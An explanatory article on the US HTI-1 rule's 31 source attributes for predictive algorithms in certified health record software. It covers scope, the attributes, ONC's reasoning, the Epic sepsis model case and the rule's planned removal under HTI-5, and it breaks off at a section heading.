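# The 31 source attributes that the HTI-1 rule requires for predictive algorithms in certified health IT

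## What the rule covers and whom it binds

The HTI-1 rule is a United States federal regulation that requires developers of certified health record software to give users 31 pieces of information, called source attributes, about each predictive algorithm they supply. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), wrote the rule. The attributes describe what an algorithm is for, what data went into it, how well it performed in testing and how its developer maintains it. For example, if a hospital's software flags patients at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, staff can use the attributes to find out what kind of patients the developer tested the alert on.

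The requirement has applied since 1 January 2025 and remains in force for only a few more weeks. On 28 October 2026, ONC published a second rule, HTI-5, which removes the attributes. *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review of HTI-5 that the Government Accountability Office sent to Congress in November 2026, gives the effective date as 28 December 2026, with three amendments following on 1 January 2027. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart*, which dates from the proposal stage, puts the change to decision support tools on the earlier date.

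### The certification program

ONC oversees a certification program for health record software. A developer submits a product to an ONC-authorized certification body, which checks it against one or more criteria. Each criterion describes something the software must be able to do, such as sending an electronic case report to a public health agency. The program had 60 criteria before HTI-5, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog essay on the removal.

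No law requires developers to take part in the certification program. Congress asked for a voluntary program in the HITECH Act of 2009, and HTI-5, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), still describes it as voluntary. But hospitals need certified software to take part in the interoperability programs of Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older and disabled people, and Medicare pays less to hospitals that fall short of those programs' terms. A company that wants to sell record software to American hospitals therefore has little choice but to certify it. *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the law firm Mintz, puts the program's reach at more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians.

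The source attributes are part of one criterion, "decision support interventions", at 45 CFR 170.315(b)(11). A decision support intervention (DSI) is a software function, such as an alert or a risk score, that supports decisions about care. The criterion replaced an older one for "clinical decision support". ONC also made the new criterion part of the definition of a "Base EHR", the minimum set of functions that a certified electronic health record must have, so developers cannot leave it out. Either criterion satisfied that definition through 31 December 2024, but only the new one did after that.

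HTI-1 came out on 9 January 2024, and a correction notice from ONC (2024) moved its effective date from 8 February to 11 March, which left developers under ten months before the deadline. ONC lengthened the timetable for nearly every other standard and criterion in the rule after developers and others commented on the proposal. It kept the original date for decision support, arguing in the text of HTI-1, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2024), that the technology was changing quickly and that much of the required functionality already existed under the old criterion.

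The requirement applies to developers of certified software. It does not apply to hospitals, clinicians, or an AI company whose general-purpose model a hospital connects to its records on its own initiative. A certified developer must fill in the attributes only for predictive tools that it supplies as part of its certified product, a condition that has some qualifications. According to ONC's guide to the criterion, a developer can earn the certification without supplying any predictive tools.

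### Which tools count as predictive

ONC defines a predictive DSI as technology that supports decision-making with algorithms or models that "derive relationships from training data" and then produce a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. Whether a tool meets this definition depends mostly on whether it derives relationships from training data. Examples include a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis from patterns in earlier patients' records and a neural network that detects malignant tumors in scans.

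People write the rules in an evidence-based DSI. One of ONC's examples is a prompt for a follow-up appointment within 12 weeks, based on the recommendations of the United States Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel on preventive care. Another is the SOFA score, which grades organ failure on a scale that experts set by consensus. A sepsis model and a SOFA score can therefore appear side by side for the same patient and serve rather similar purposes, yet fall under different parts of the criterion. ONC also limits the evidence-based category to tools that the software actively presents to users during clinical work and that bear on a patient's care, which excludes rules that run in the background to manage an organization's resources.

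An algorithm can be a predictive DSI however simple its mathematics is. Many of the scores that doctors have used for years are regression equations, in which the software multiplies patient values by a few coefficients and adds the results. These are predictive DSIs if the coefficients were fitted to data. ONC names LACE+, which estimates the risk of readmission or death after a hospital stay, the standard equations for estimating kidney function from a blood test, and APACHE IV, which predicts deaths in intensive care and was built in 2006 on data from 45 hospitals and more than 100,000 people. ONC declined one commenter's request to restrict the definition to machine learning and leave out predictions already common in medical practice.

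The rule does not cover body mass index, because its formula, weight divided by height squared, was not learned from a data set. Growth charts are a less clear case, because their parameters come from a national sample of children. But ONC reasons that a chart describes the distribution of a single variable, such as weight, and does not relate one variable to another.

ONC also leaves out models that rely solely on unsupervised learning, which look for patterns in data without a known outcome. Software that decides whether two records belong to the same patient often resembles this type. ONC excludes these models because developers would have no known outcome to check the output against, so they could not fill in many of the attributes on accuracy and fairness.

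ONC kept large language models within the rule, although some commenters argued that they differ fundamentally from risk scores and that the rule would sweep in makers of general-purpose AI. ONC argued that a language model trains on text in which the next word serves as the known answer, so its developer can measure its accuracy. It also argued that such models are not complete "black-boxes" and that users can be given useful information about them. The rule would likely cover a model that drafts clinical notes, since such a model supports a decision about what to write in the record.

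The conclusion seems reasonable, but the argument for it is weaker than it appears. Skill at predicting the next word is little evidence of whether a draft note has left out an allergy, which a doctor would want to know. ONC partly concedes this when it adds that evaluation for a specific use "may also be beneficial". It also describes the 31 attributes as a minimum and encourages developers to add others where they fit the tool better.

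Many commenters wanted the word "clinical" in the definition, which would have excluded administrative software. ONC also refused this change, because algorithms for scheduling or for distributing supplies can affect the care people get. It cited *Overbooked and Overlooked* (Samorani and colleagues, 2021), on racial bias in machine-learning systems for medical appointments. A scheduling tool is therefore a predictive DSI if it learned from data and its output supports decisions. A simulation of operating-room use is not a predictive DSI if its developer entered the assumptions by hand. Software that routes patients' messages to staff is likely a predictive DSI if it learned from who answered similar messages in the past, but it is not one if it sorts messages by type under fixed rules.

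ONC rejected two other proposals to narrow the rule's scope. Some commenters proposed covering only high-risk tools. ONC replied that grading the risk of software that may indirectly affect millions of people would be complicated and would not reduce confusion. Others proposed exempting products that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already regulates as medical devices. ONC replied that the two agencies have separate powers and purposes, and that a manufacturer with FDA authorization would already have much of the required information.

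The definition is broad, and ONC does not judge borderline cases product by product. It published a list of examples that "would likely" or "would likely not" qualify, and its guide leaves each developer to decide whether a given function meets the definition. The developer of a borderline tool therefore makes the initial decision about whether it must give customers any information about that tool.

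### From four attributes to a "model card"

The idea of showing users the source of computerized advice predates the current interest in AI. Congress included the capacity to "provide clinical decision support" in its definition of a qualified electronic health record, and ONC adopted its first criterion for such support in 2010. In June 2011 an advisory committee recommended that software display the source or citation behind its advice, and ONC acted on that in 2012. The *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health IT trade association, lists the four older attributes: the bibliographic citation, the developer, the funding source, and the dates of release and revision.

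Those four attributes suit an alert based on a published guideline. A doctor who doubts the alert can look up the guideline, see who paid for the work and check whether it is out of date. The attributes are much less useful for a model trained on data. A citation may lead to a paper about the method, but the doctor may still not know which patients were in the training set or whether the model works on anyone else. The longer list in HTI-1 is meant to provide that missing information.

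Researchers had been working on the same problem for some years when ONC proposed the rule in April 2023. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short standard document that accompanies a machine-learning model and describes its purpose, data, performance and limits. Sendak and colleagues followed in 2020 with "model facts" labels for clinicians. ONC cited both papers in HTI-1, the second as an example of "model nutrition labels". ONC's page on the HTI-5 proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, refers to the rule's "model card" requirements, and the trade press also uses the term, as in Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026).

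The source attributes can fairly be described as a "model card" in content, since someone who knew Mitchell's format would recognize most of them. But a model's makers usually publish a model card as a single document that anyone can read, and they choose how much detail to include. Source attributes are a fixed list of fields inside a hospital's software, and the hospital can let only staff it has identified see them. An outside researcher who wants to compare two companies' sepsis models has no right to see their source attributes.

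Like a nutrition label, the rule requires the same headings for every product in the category and leaves the buyer to decide what to do about them, without banning products that compare poorly. But food labels state fixed quantities in fixed units, so shoppers can easily compare the salt in two cans. ONC did not prescribe which performance measures developers must report, and two developers may choose different ones. Even an accurate figure is only part of what a new user needs to know, because a model that did well on one hospital's patients may do badly on another's.

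### Information without a pass mark

ONC wanted users to be able to judge for themselves whether a predictive tool is fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe (FAVES). It said explicitly that it would not approve models or guarantee their quality. The rule sets no minimum accuracy and no limit on how much a model's performance may differ between groups of patients, so a developer whose model performs poorly can still comply by disclosing that.

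ONC said it stopped there mainly because setting thresholds would be premature. Industry groups and academics were still developing ways to test for these five qualities, had reached no consensus, and were not applying their methods widely or consistently.

Several commenters thought disclosure was too weak because they doubted it would ensure that developers had validated their tools for all patient populations. One objected that the proposal did not require testing for equity. ONC replied that users could check, before relying on a tool, whether its developer had done such testing. This answers the objection only if someone checks, and ONC confirmed that the rule does not require users to review the attributes, though it noted that some users may have duties under anti-discrimination law. In *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024), ONC urged clinicians to ask their leadership and their software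 developers to "show me the source attributes!"

A minority objected that the proposal went too far. Some considered any policy on AI premature. Others argued that ONC's authority over certification did not extend to software outside the program that merely connects to certified products. ONC rejected the legal argument, noting that Congress, knowing that technology changes, had included decision support in the definition of an electronic health record without specific limits. But ONC narrowed the duties in the final rule to tools that developers supply themselves, which addressed much of the complaint.

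HTI-1 also gave developers a separate duty to manage the risks of each predictive DSI they supply. They must analyze those risks, act to reduce them, govern how they acquire and use data, and publish a summary of these practices. HTI-5 removes that duty as well.

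## What the 31 attributes ask for

HTI-1 sorts the 31 attributes into nine groups. The table below paraphrases the regulation text in ONC's guide to the criterion, *Decision support interventions*. Evidence-based DSIs have their own list of 13 attributes, which includes the four older ones and nine on whether the tool uses particular kinds of patient data.

| Group | What the developer must state | Number |
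|---|---|---|
| Details and output | 1. Developer's name and contact information<br>2. Who funded the technical implementation<br>3. What value the tool produces<br>4. Whether that value is a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation, analysis or something else | 4 |
| Purpose | 5. Intended use<br>6. Intended patients<br>7. Intended users<br>8. Intended role in decisions, such as informing or replacing clinical management | 4 |
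| Cautioned out-of-scope use | 9. Tasks, situations or populations to avoid<br>10. Known risks, unsuitable settings or uses, and limitations | 2 |
| Development details and input features | 11. Criteria for including or excluding data from the training set<br>12. Which of nine demographic, social and health variables the tool uses as inputs<br>13. Demographic representativeness<br>14. Relevance of the training data to the intended setting | 4 |
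| Process to ensure fairness | 15. Approach to making the output fair<br>16. Approaches to managing, reducing or eliminating bias | 2 |
| External validation process | 17. Source or setting of the external data<br>18. Who did the testing<br>19. Demographic representativeness of the external data<br>20. How the testing worked | 4 |
| Quantitative measures of performance | 21. Validity in test data from the same source as the training data<br>22. Fairness in those test data<br>23. Validity in external data<br>24. Fairness in external data<br>25. References to studies of the tool's effect on outcomes, such as deaths or length of stay | 5 |
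| Ongoing maintenance | 26. How, and how often, validity is monitored<br>27. Validity in local data<br>28. How, and how often, fairness is monitored<br>29. Fairness in local data | 4 |
| Updates and continued validation | 30. How, and how often, the tool is updated<br>31. How often performance is corrected after problems with validity or fairness come to light | 2 |

ONC chose the attributes after reviewing 17 sets of reporting guidelines from industry and academia. It favored items that appeared in many of the guidelines, that users could interpret, that helped reveal bias, or that showed whether a model would work outside the setting where it was developed. About a third of the attributes concern demographics, fairness or bias.

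### Output, purpose and limits

The third attribute identifies the outcome in the training data that the model learned to predict, such as whether a patient with heart failure returned to the hospital within 30 days. Users can easily take a score to mean something else. ONC gave the example of a widely used algorithm for finding patients with high health needs, which Obermeyer and colleagues studied in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). The algorithm predicted the cost of patients' care, not their health. Black patients had less access to care, so their care cost less, and the algorithm gave them lower scores than White patients with similar numbers of chronic conditions. A hospital that knew the score was based on predicted cost would at least have had a reason to doubt that it measured need.

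The attributes that describe a tool's purpose are meant to keep users from applying a sound prediction to the wrong decision. ONC described a model that predicts a patient's risk of death. A hospital might use it for triage, to decide who needs intensive care first. But the patients in the training data had already gone through triage. If prompt care saved many of the sickest, the model may rate similar patients as fairly low risk. The hospital would know not to use the model this way if its stated purpose were limited to decisions after triage.

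Developers must also describe uses they caution against. In ONC's sample wording, a model for hospital inpatients might perform poorly in the emergency department, where there may be too little data on each patient.

### Training data and inputs

A model can learn only from the patients in its training data. ONC noted that a model for predicting heart attacks may work poorly for women if few women were in the data, because their diagnostic patterns differ from men's. Users can start checking for such gaps by reading the inclusion and exclusion criteria. If a developer left out everyone under 18, for example, a children's hospital has little reason to trust the model.

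The attribute on inputs covers nine variables: race, ethnicity, language, sexual orientation, gender identity, sex, date of birth, social determinants of health and health status assessments. Social determinants are living conditions that affect health, such as unreliable access to food. Health status assessments include disability, pregnancy and smoking.

Developers do not have to list any other inputs, so a doctor can find out whether a sepsis model uses race, but not necessarily whether it uses antibiotic orders. Knowing about the orders could matter a great deal, because a model that relies on them may raise the alarm only after a doctor suspects an infection.

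The developer must also describe how well different groups are represented in the training data, at least for whichever of the nine variables the model uses as inputs. If a model does not use race as an input, a developer could therefore read the rule as not requiring a racial breakdown of the data, even though the model can still perform worse for a racial group that was scarce in them.

The last attribute in the group is a description of how relevant the training data are to the setting where the tool will be used. For instance, a developer that trained its model on data from large teaching hospitals would have to explain how relevant those data are to a small rural clinic.

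### Validity and fairness

Six of the 31 attributes report results for validity and fairness, each in three kinds of data. ONC describes validity as how well a model's output matches what happened to patients whose outcomes are known. The fairness measures compare the accuracy of the output across groups of patients.

The first kind of test data comes from the same source as the training data, commonly patient records that the developer set aside. A good result shows only that the model works on new patients from the same place. External data come from a different source, so they give better evidence that the model will work elsewhere, especially if someone other than the developer did the testing. Local data come from the hospital or practice that uses the tool and are the most relevant to its staff. ONC recognized that small practices may have too few patients or staff to run a local test,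 and developers may mark some of these attributes as unavailable.

Suppose a developer tests a sepsis alert on 1,000 patients, of whom 100 develop sepsis. The alert flags 200 patients, including 80 of those 100. One measure of its validity is sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases it catches, which is 80% here.

To measure fairness, the developer could compare how often the alert misses sepsis in men and in women. Suppose the 100 sepsis patients are 60 men and 40 women, and the alert misses 6 of the men and 14 of the women. It then misses 10% of cases in men and 35% in women, which most people would call unfair.

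But the developer could choose a different measure. Suppose the 200 flagged patients are 135 men, 54 of whom have sepsis, and 65 women, 26 of whom have sepsis. A flag is correct 40% of the time for both sexes, so the alert looks fair by this measure. ONC named both comparisons as examples of fairness measures, and a developer could comply by reporting only the more favorable one.

Measures like these also depend on the outcome the model predicts. An algorithm that predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients would score well on them, even if it greatly underestimated Black patients' need for care. Users have to read the fairness figures together with the description of the output.

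These figures don't show whether patients do better when doctors use the tool. An accurate alert may not help patients if it comes too late or if staff ignore it. ONC said the best guide to whether and how to use a tool is evidence of its effect on health and other goals. Attribute 25 covers references to any studies of these effects. ONC added that such studies may cover few settings or kinds of patients, so users should consider them alongside the other measures.

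### What the developer decides

The rule requires a measure of validity and a measure of fairness but does not specify which ones to use. ONC argued that the right choice depends on the tool. For a yes-or-no alert, it suggested that sensitivity might be more useful than the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, a common summary of how well a model separates patients with a condition from those without it. Clinicians know sensitivity from diagnostic tests, and it describes the alert at the threshold in use, while the area under the curve averages over all thresholds. Neither measure suits a model that predicts a quantity, such as days in the hospital. A developer might instead report the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between predicted and actual values.

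Developers also decide which groups to compare. ONC listed race, sex, age, language, disability and veteran status among the likely candidates, but said the relevant groups would vary by model.

The rule also does not set a format for this information. Several commenters wanted a standard one, arguing that it would make the information more consistent and easier to digest. Without it, they said, each organization would document its tools in its own way, and clinicians who changed jobs would have to learn a new system. One commenter suggested that ONC produce a template that developers of decision support could use to pass the information to electronic health record companies. ONC had asked in the proposal whether machine-readable attributes would make tools easier to compare.

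ONC declined to set a format in the final rule. It said that it knew of no consensus on one and that industry, academia and nonprofit groups were well placed to develop it. It also declined to set metrics, for similar reasons. A society of radiologists or oncologists, for example, might recommend how to measure the fairness of a model that predicts melanoma.

This is a good argument against a single metric for all predictive tools, since a sepsis alert and a scheduling model have little in common, but it is less convincing for tools of the same kind. ONC could have required every yes-or-no alert to report its sensitivity and how often its flags are correct, and let developers add other measures. Without that minimum, a hospital choosing between two sepsis alerts may find sensitivity reported for one and the area under the curve for the other, and it cannot convert one into the other.

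### How the list changed from the proposal

ONC described its April 2023 proposal as adding 14 attributes for predictive tools, in four groups. But predictive tools would also have needed the seven attributes proposed for evidence-based tools. Counting each separately numbered entry at the lowest level, the total for predictive tools therefore rose from 21 in the proposal to 31 in the final rule. The table compares the proposed text (Federal Register, 2023) with the final text.

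| Proposed attribute | Proposed | Final | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bibliographic citation | 1 | 0 | Dropped |
| Release and revision dates | 1 | 0 | Dropped |
| Developer | 1 | 1 | Contact information added |
| Funding source | 1 | 1 | Kept |
| Use of demographic, social and health status data | 3 | 1 | Merged |
| Output | 1 | 2 | Split into value and type |
| Intended use | 1 | 4 | Split into use, patients, users and role |
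| Cautioned out-of-scope use | 1 | 2 | Split into cautions and known limits |
| Input features, with training and test data | 1 | 3 | Split into criteria, representativeness and relevance |
| Process to ensure fairness | 1 | 2 | Split into approach to fairness and handling of bias |
| External validation process | 1 | 4 | Split into source, tester, representativeness and method |
| Validity and fairness in test and external data | 4 | 4 | Kept |
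| References to studies of outcomes | 1 | 1 | Kept |
| Validity and fairness in local data | 2 | 2 | Kept |
| Update and assessment schedule | 1 | 4 | Split into monitoring of validity, monitoring of fairness, updates and corrections |
| **Total** | **21** | **31** | |

The list grew by ten entries, but the demands on developers grew much less, because ONC had already explained in the proposal what each broad attribute should contain. For example, the description of external validation was to include who did the testing, where the data came from, which patients were in the data and how the testing worked, and these became four separate attributes. ONC had asked for comments on splitting external validation, intended use and input features, and it split all three.

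The change still matters because a developer could have filled in a single broad field with one vague sentence. With four fields, a hospital can more easily notice that the developer has not said who did the testing.

ONC proposed that the description of the data cover sample size, missing values and the information a model needs to make accurate predictions. It also proposed that developers explain the logic behind a model's intended use. The final regulation lists none of these separately, and it no longer requires a general description of the test data.

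The dates are probably the more important of the two attributes ONC dropped for predictive tools. Users can read how often a developer updates its model, but no attribute gives the date of the last update.

ONC considered 16 other items but made none of them a separate attribute. They included how a developer chose the cut-off for "high risk", how precise the performance figures are, and whether a model keeps learning after a hospital installs it. Another was calibration, which compares predicted risks with actual rates. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk of sepsis will develop it.

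### Objections and ONC's reasons

Trade secrets were a major concern. Technology companies, insurers and trade associations told ONC that the attributes would expose proprietary information, and some feared that competitors could reconstruct their algorithms. Many of these comments were vague. When ONC looked further, commenters said the proprietary information was how a developer chooses a model's input and output variables, the model's parameters (the numerical values it learns in training) and the results of tuning it. One commenter considered a model's output to be intellectual property as well.

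ONC replied that medical journals already expect much of the same information from researchers who publish studies of predictive models. It said it had added detail to the regulation to clarify how much developers must disclose, and that they need not give parameters or explain exactly how they define or transform variables. It also limited the inputs developers must report to the nine variables, because companies spend money finding useful inputs. It did not accept that a short description of the output would reveal a trade secret, and it thought the need for transparency outweighed any remaining concerns.

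The limit on inputs is a real concession that disadvantages users. The nine variables help them look for bias but reveal little about how a model reaches its result. Some commenters had proposed, as a compromise, that developers name broad classes of data, such as laboratory results or medications, without listing each item. ONC did not adopt this proposal, which would have revealed little about a model's design and could have helped doctors see whether an alert depends on treatment they have already ordered.

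Other commenters called the list too prescriptive and warned that it would stifle innovation. ONC answered that researchers had still been able to innovate under similar guidelines, and that it had not dictated which measures to use. Some worried about patients' privacy, but ONC saw no risk because the required details describe groups, not individuals.

ONC refused to exempt medical devices that the FDA already regulates, but said it had worked with the FDA to align the two sets of requirements. Federal law does not treat some decision support software as a medical device if, among other conditions, professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations. ONC said ten of the 31 attributes could help a developer meet that condition, including all four about the algorithm's purpose and all four about its development and inputs.

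## How users see and edit the attributes

### Who fills in the attributes

Developers must fill in the attributes for tools "supplied by the health IT developer as part of its Health IT Module" (the certified product, or a certified part of one). ONC reads this phrase as covering any predictive tool that the developer explicitly offers its customers, whoever built it.

The April 2023 proposal was much wider. It covered any predictive DSI that the software "enables or interfaces with", including tools that run elsewhere and only send their results to the record. Each developer would have declared whether its product enabled or interfaced with a predictive DSI. Developers objected that they often could not know, because customers can connect outside apps to their records, and a correct "no" could become wrong when a customer later connected a model. ONC agreed, dropped the declaration, and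 chose wording under which a customer's decisions don't change the developer's duties.

Under the final wording, a developer must complete the attributes for models that it or one of its subsidiaries built.

A developer has the same duty for an outside model that it includes in its product. ONC's examples are the published readmission score LACE+ and another company's large language model. The developer has to get the information from the model's maker. ONC expected this to be manageable, since the two companies would probably have a formal agreement and work closely together. But the rule does not bind the model's maker, and several commenters pointed out that nothing would compel it to hand over the information or reopen an existing contract.

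If a hospital builds its own model or buys one from another company, the developer of the health record software does not have to fill in the attributes, even if the model uses data from the record and its score appears there. The software must still provide the fields so that the hospital can complete them if it wants to.

Two sepsis scores could therefore appear in the same record, one with full documentation and one with none. The proposal would have required the software to flag the second score's missing documentation. Healthcare IT News' *ONC inks final health IT certification rule* quotes the agency as saying it dropped this requirement. Some commenters had argued that a "not available" label would disparage outside companies and mislead users.

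ONC hoped that market pressure would fill the gaps. It compared predictive tools to used cars, which buyers are more likely to trust if they come with a full history report. The comparison fits a hospital that asks to see the attributes before choosing a model, but it has little relevance to staff who have to use a model the hospital has already bought.

David Bucciferro of the EHR Association, a trade group for health record software companies, told Healthcare IT News that even with the narrower wording, the work would be "daunting" in the time allowed.

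### Who can read them

The software must give "a limited set of identified users" access to complete, up-to-date descriptions of the attributes in plain language. The hospital or practice chooses these users, and ONC said they could be any number of people in any combination of roles. One hospital might keep the attributes on a central page linked from the screen where doctors see the score. Another might restrict access to the staff who choose and install software.

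Under the final rule, a doctor who receives a sepsis alert may have no way to open its attributes. The proposed rule would have required the software to show the attributes directly or let users reach them by clicking through or following a link. ONC dropped this requirement after some commenters worried that it would clutter screens and discourage better designs. Neither version required the attributes to appear automatically with each alert.

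One commenter argued that most of the information is useful when an organization buys or installs a tool, not while a doctor is treating a patient. ONC thought it would be useful at both times. A doctor could check, for example, whether the hospital had tested the tool recently and whether it worked well for similar patients.

Commenters also asked who the plain-language descriptions were for. ONC answered that plain language is language "the intended audience can readily understand and use", which lets the developer choose the audience. For example, a nurse may not understand a sentence about the area under the curve that is plain to a data scientist.

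Some commenters wanted the attributes in the public domain, but ONC declined to require this "at this time" and said it might consider wider access once the industry had more experience.

The public has two indirect ways to see the attributes. The certification program protects customers' right to discuss their software publicly, and ONC confirmed that this includes the source attributes. A hospital could therefore publish what its developer had told it about a sepsis model. Patients may also have a right to see them under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, which generally lets patients see the information their providers hold about them. ONC said this "could include" the source attributes of a predictive tool used in a decision about their care, but a patient would first have to know that the hospital had used one.

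### When information is missing

The regulation names 11 of the 31 attributes for which the software may state that information is not available:

- the source, tester, demographics and method of any external validation (attributes 17 to 20)
- validity and fairness in external data (23 and 24)
- references to studies of outcomes (25)
- validity and fairness in local data (27 and 29)
- how often the developer updates the tool and corrects its performance (30 and 31)

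Most of these depend on work that may never have been done, such as external testing. The reason for including the last two is less clear, since a developer should know how often it updates its own model.

One commenter warned that the proposal set no limit on missing information, so developers could leave out anything that made a tool look biased. ONC replied that the final rule solved this problem by allowing missing information only in the listed attributes.

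In HTI-1, ONC made an allowance for models taken from published research, such as APACHE IV. A developer that uses one may not have the original training data, so ONC allows it to report that it can't describe the patients in those data or calculate validity and fairness in test data from the same source. ONC encouraged organizations to run external tests of these models instead.

In September 2024, ONC added a clarification to its guide to the criterion, *Decision support interventions*, instructing developers to enter "Unknown" whenever they lack the information for an attribute, for instance because the tool is many years old. They must first make a diligent effort to find it. This is sensible for old tools, but it applies to all 31 attributes, and a user who reads "Unknown" can't tell how hard the developer looked.

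### What users can change

The software must also let selected users record and change any of the 31 attributes and add new ones. A hospital could add an attribute the list leaves out, such as a model's calibration or the date of its last update.

ONC wanted hospitals to be able to document models they build themselves or buy elsewhere in the same place as the tools their health record developer supplies. It noted that doctors may use a model without knowing how their hospital's data specialists built or tested it. Every product certified to the criterion must therefore have fields for the attributes, even if its developer supplies no predictive tools. Users also need to edit the attributes of supplied tools, because the hospital is often the only organization that can measure how well a tool works on its own patients.

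Most commenters opposed the editing proposal, but ONC kept it largely unchanged. According to *Decision support interventions*, developers must provide the editing function but are not responsible for the accuracy of what users enter.

Edits create a risk that the hospital's version will diverge from the developer's. Suppose a developer describes the intended patients of a sepsis alert as adults on general wards. The hospital tests the alert in its emergency department, is satisfied with the result, and adds emergency patients to the field. A doctor who joins the hospital a year later may assume that the developer tested the alert on emergency patients.

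If the developer revises its description, the new text could erase the hospital's note, or the hospital's text could hide the revision. The criterion does not require software to keep the developer's original wording or to show who wrote each entry. It does allow developers to display both versions side by side, which could prevent much of the confusion.

### Keeping the information current

Since 1 January 2025, developers have had to keep reviewing the attributes of the tools they supply and update those attributes as necessary. The rule sets no interval for these reviews. ONC added the requirement partly because commenters worried that the information might be inaccurate or out of date. ONC argued that models and the data behind them change, and that an outdated description could lead a hospital to use a tool on the wrong patients.

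The duty also applies to missing information. If a developer has marked local validity as unavailable and later obtains a figure, it must make that figure available to users. A developer that earned certification without supplying any predictive tools must complete the attributes if it starts supplying such a tool.

The checks on these requirements are light. According to *Decision support interventions*, a developer meets the criterion's testing requirement by attesting that its product complies, and the certification body verifies that the developer has done so. A user who knows the tool well may therefore be the first to notice that a description is out of date.

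### Trade secrets and outside companies

The proposal's wide scope strengthened the trade-secret objection. Small companies also worried about who would see the attributes, because a startup that wanted hospitals to use its model might have had to give details to a large electronic health record developer with a competing product. Commenters feared that the developer could misuse the information or refuse to display it.

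ONC replied that the final scope largely removed this problem. A startup can give its attributes directly to the hospital, which enters them in the fields that the software must provide. A record developer may also choose to build a way for outside companies to enter attributes that the developer cannot read.

This is a good answer for models that hospitals buy directly. It is weaker for a model that the record developer includes in its own product, because the developer must then keep the attributes complete and current, which it can hardly do without seeing them. The startup could ask for a confidentiality clause, but hospitals would still be free to discuss the attributes publicly.

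Some commenters asked for a right to withhold or redact anything a developer considered proprietary. ONC did not grant this right and relied instead on limiting the detail that the attributes require. This seems the better choice, because such a right would have let each developer decide which of the 31 attributes to disclose.

### The Epic sepsis model

A dispute from before the rule shows how the attributes could work. Epic, a large maker of hospital record software, supplied a model that estimated each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals used it. Epic had trained it on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, and reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better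 than guessing.

Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the model on 27,697 patients over 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of those stays, and the model's AUC was 0.63. The results appeared in JAMA Internal Medicine as *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021).

If the hospital had set the alert at a score of 6, which was within the range Epic recommended, the model would have flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. It would have caught 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%, and about 12% of its alerts would have been correct. Epic objected that the study ignored the tuning that hospitals do before they use the model.

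If HTI-1 had applied at the time, the figures could have gone into these fields:

| Attribute | Entry | Entered by |
|---|---|---|
| 14. Relevance of the training data | Three health systems, 2013 to 2015, and how they compare with the intended setting | Epic |
| 21 or 23. Validity in test or external data | AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 | Epic |
| 17, 18 and 20. External source, tester and method | University of Michigan, its researchers, 38,455 stays | Epic |
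| 23. Validity in external data | AUC of 0.63, sensitivity of 33% | Epic |
| 27. Validity in local data | AUC of 0.63, sensitivity of 33%, 12% of alerts correct | The Michigan hospital |
| Added by the hospital | Alerts in 18% of stays | The Michigan hospital |

Epic's own figure belongs under attribute 21 if its test patients came from the same source as the training data, and under 23 otherwise. The Michigan result appears twice because it is local data for Michigan and external data for everyone else. ONC said developers must share such information once someone has generated it. It did not say explicitly that this includes other people's published studies, but the attribute on who did the testing suggests that it does.

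The 31 attributes don't include how often an alert goes off, which matters a great deal to the staff who have to respond. The hospital would have to add that as an attribute.

Another hospital would have to test the model on its own patients to fill in its field for local validity, rather than copy Michigan's AUC of 0.63. It would need to run the model, preferably before staff could see the scores, and check the scores against which patients developed sepsis. A useful entry would give the AUC, the sensitivity at the hospital's chosen threshold, the number of patients and the dates.

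The entry would also have to explain which scores counted. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Fahad Kamran and colleagues tested Epic's model again on Michigan patients. The AUC was 0.87 using scores from the whole hospital stay, but 0.62 using only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell close to 0.5 using only scores from before a doctor ordered a blood culture, an early sign that the doctor suspected infection. A developer or hospital could truthfully enter 0.87 for a model that added little to what doctors already suspected.

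These results describe the first version of the model. The health news outlet STAT reported in October 2022 that Epic had overhauled it. The company changed its definition of when sepsis begins, made the model less dependent on orders for antibiotics, and advised hospitals to train it on their own data before use. Michigan's 0.63 therefore doesn't show how well later versions perform. Each hospital needs to test the model locally, since a version trained on one hospital's patients may behave differently from one trained on another's. If a hospital installed the new version but left its old result under attribute 27, staff would see the accuracy of a model the hospital no longer used.

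## Whether the requirement worked, and why it is being removed

### What ONC predicted

ONC expected that hospitals would favor more accurate models if HTI-1 let them see how accurate each one was, and that patients would benefit. It estimated the benefits for two examples, sepsis detection and hospital admissions that good outpatient care might have prevented, such as those for poorly controlled diabetes. ONC cited both again in the HTI-5 proposal of December 2025. For sepsis, it predicted savings of up to $3 billion over ten years, because hospitals would make more use of models that catch a larger share of cases.

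The prediction assumes that hospitals will read the attributes, find figures they can compare, switch to a more sensitive model, and then treat the extra patients early enough to make a difference. The rule made comparison harder by letting developers choose their own performance measures. Whether the extra patients would be treated early enough is also uncertain. A hospital can make almost any alert more sensitive by lowering the score that triggers it, but staff then get more false alarms and may start to ignore them.

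The $3 billion was the top of a range based on a forecast of how hospitals would behave, made before any of them had the attributes.

### Evidence from outside the agency

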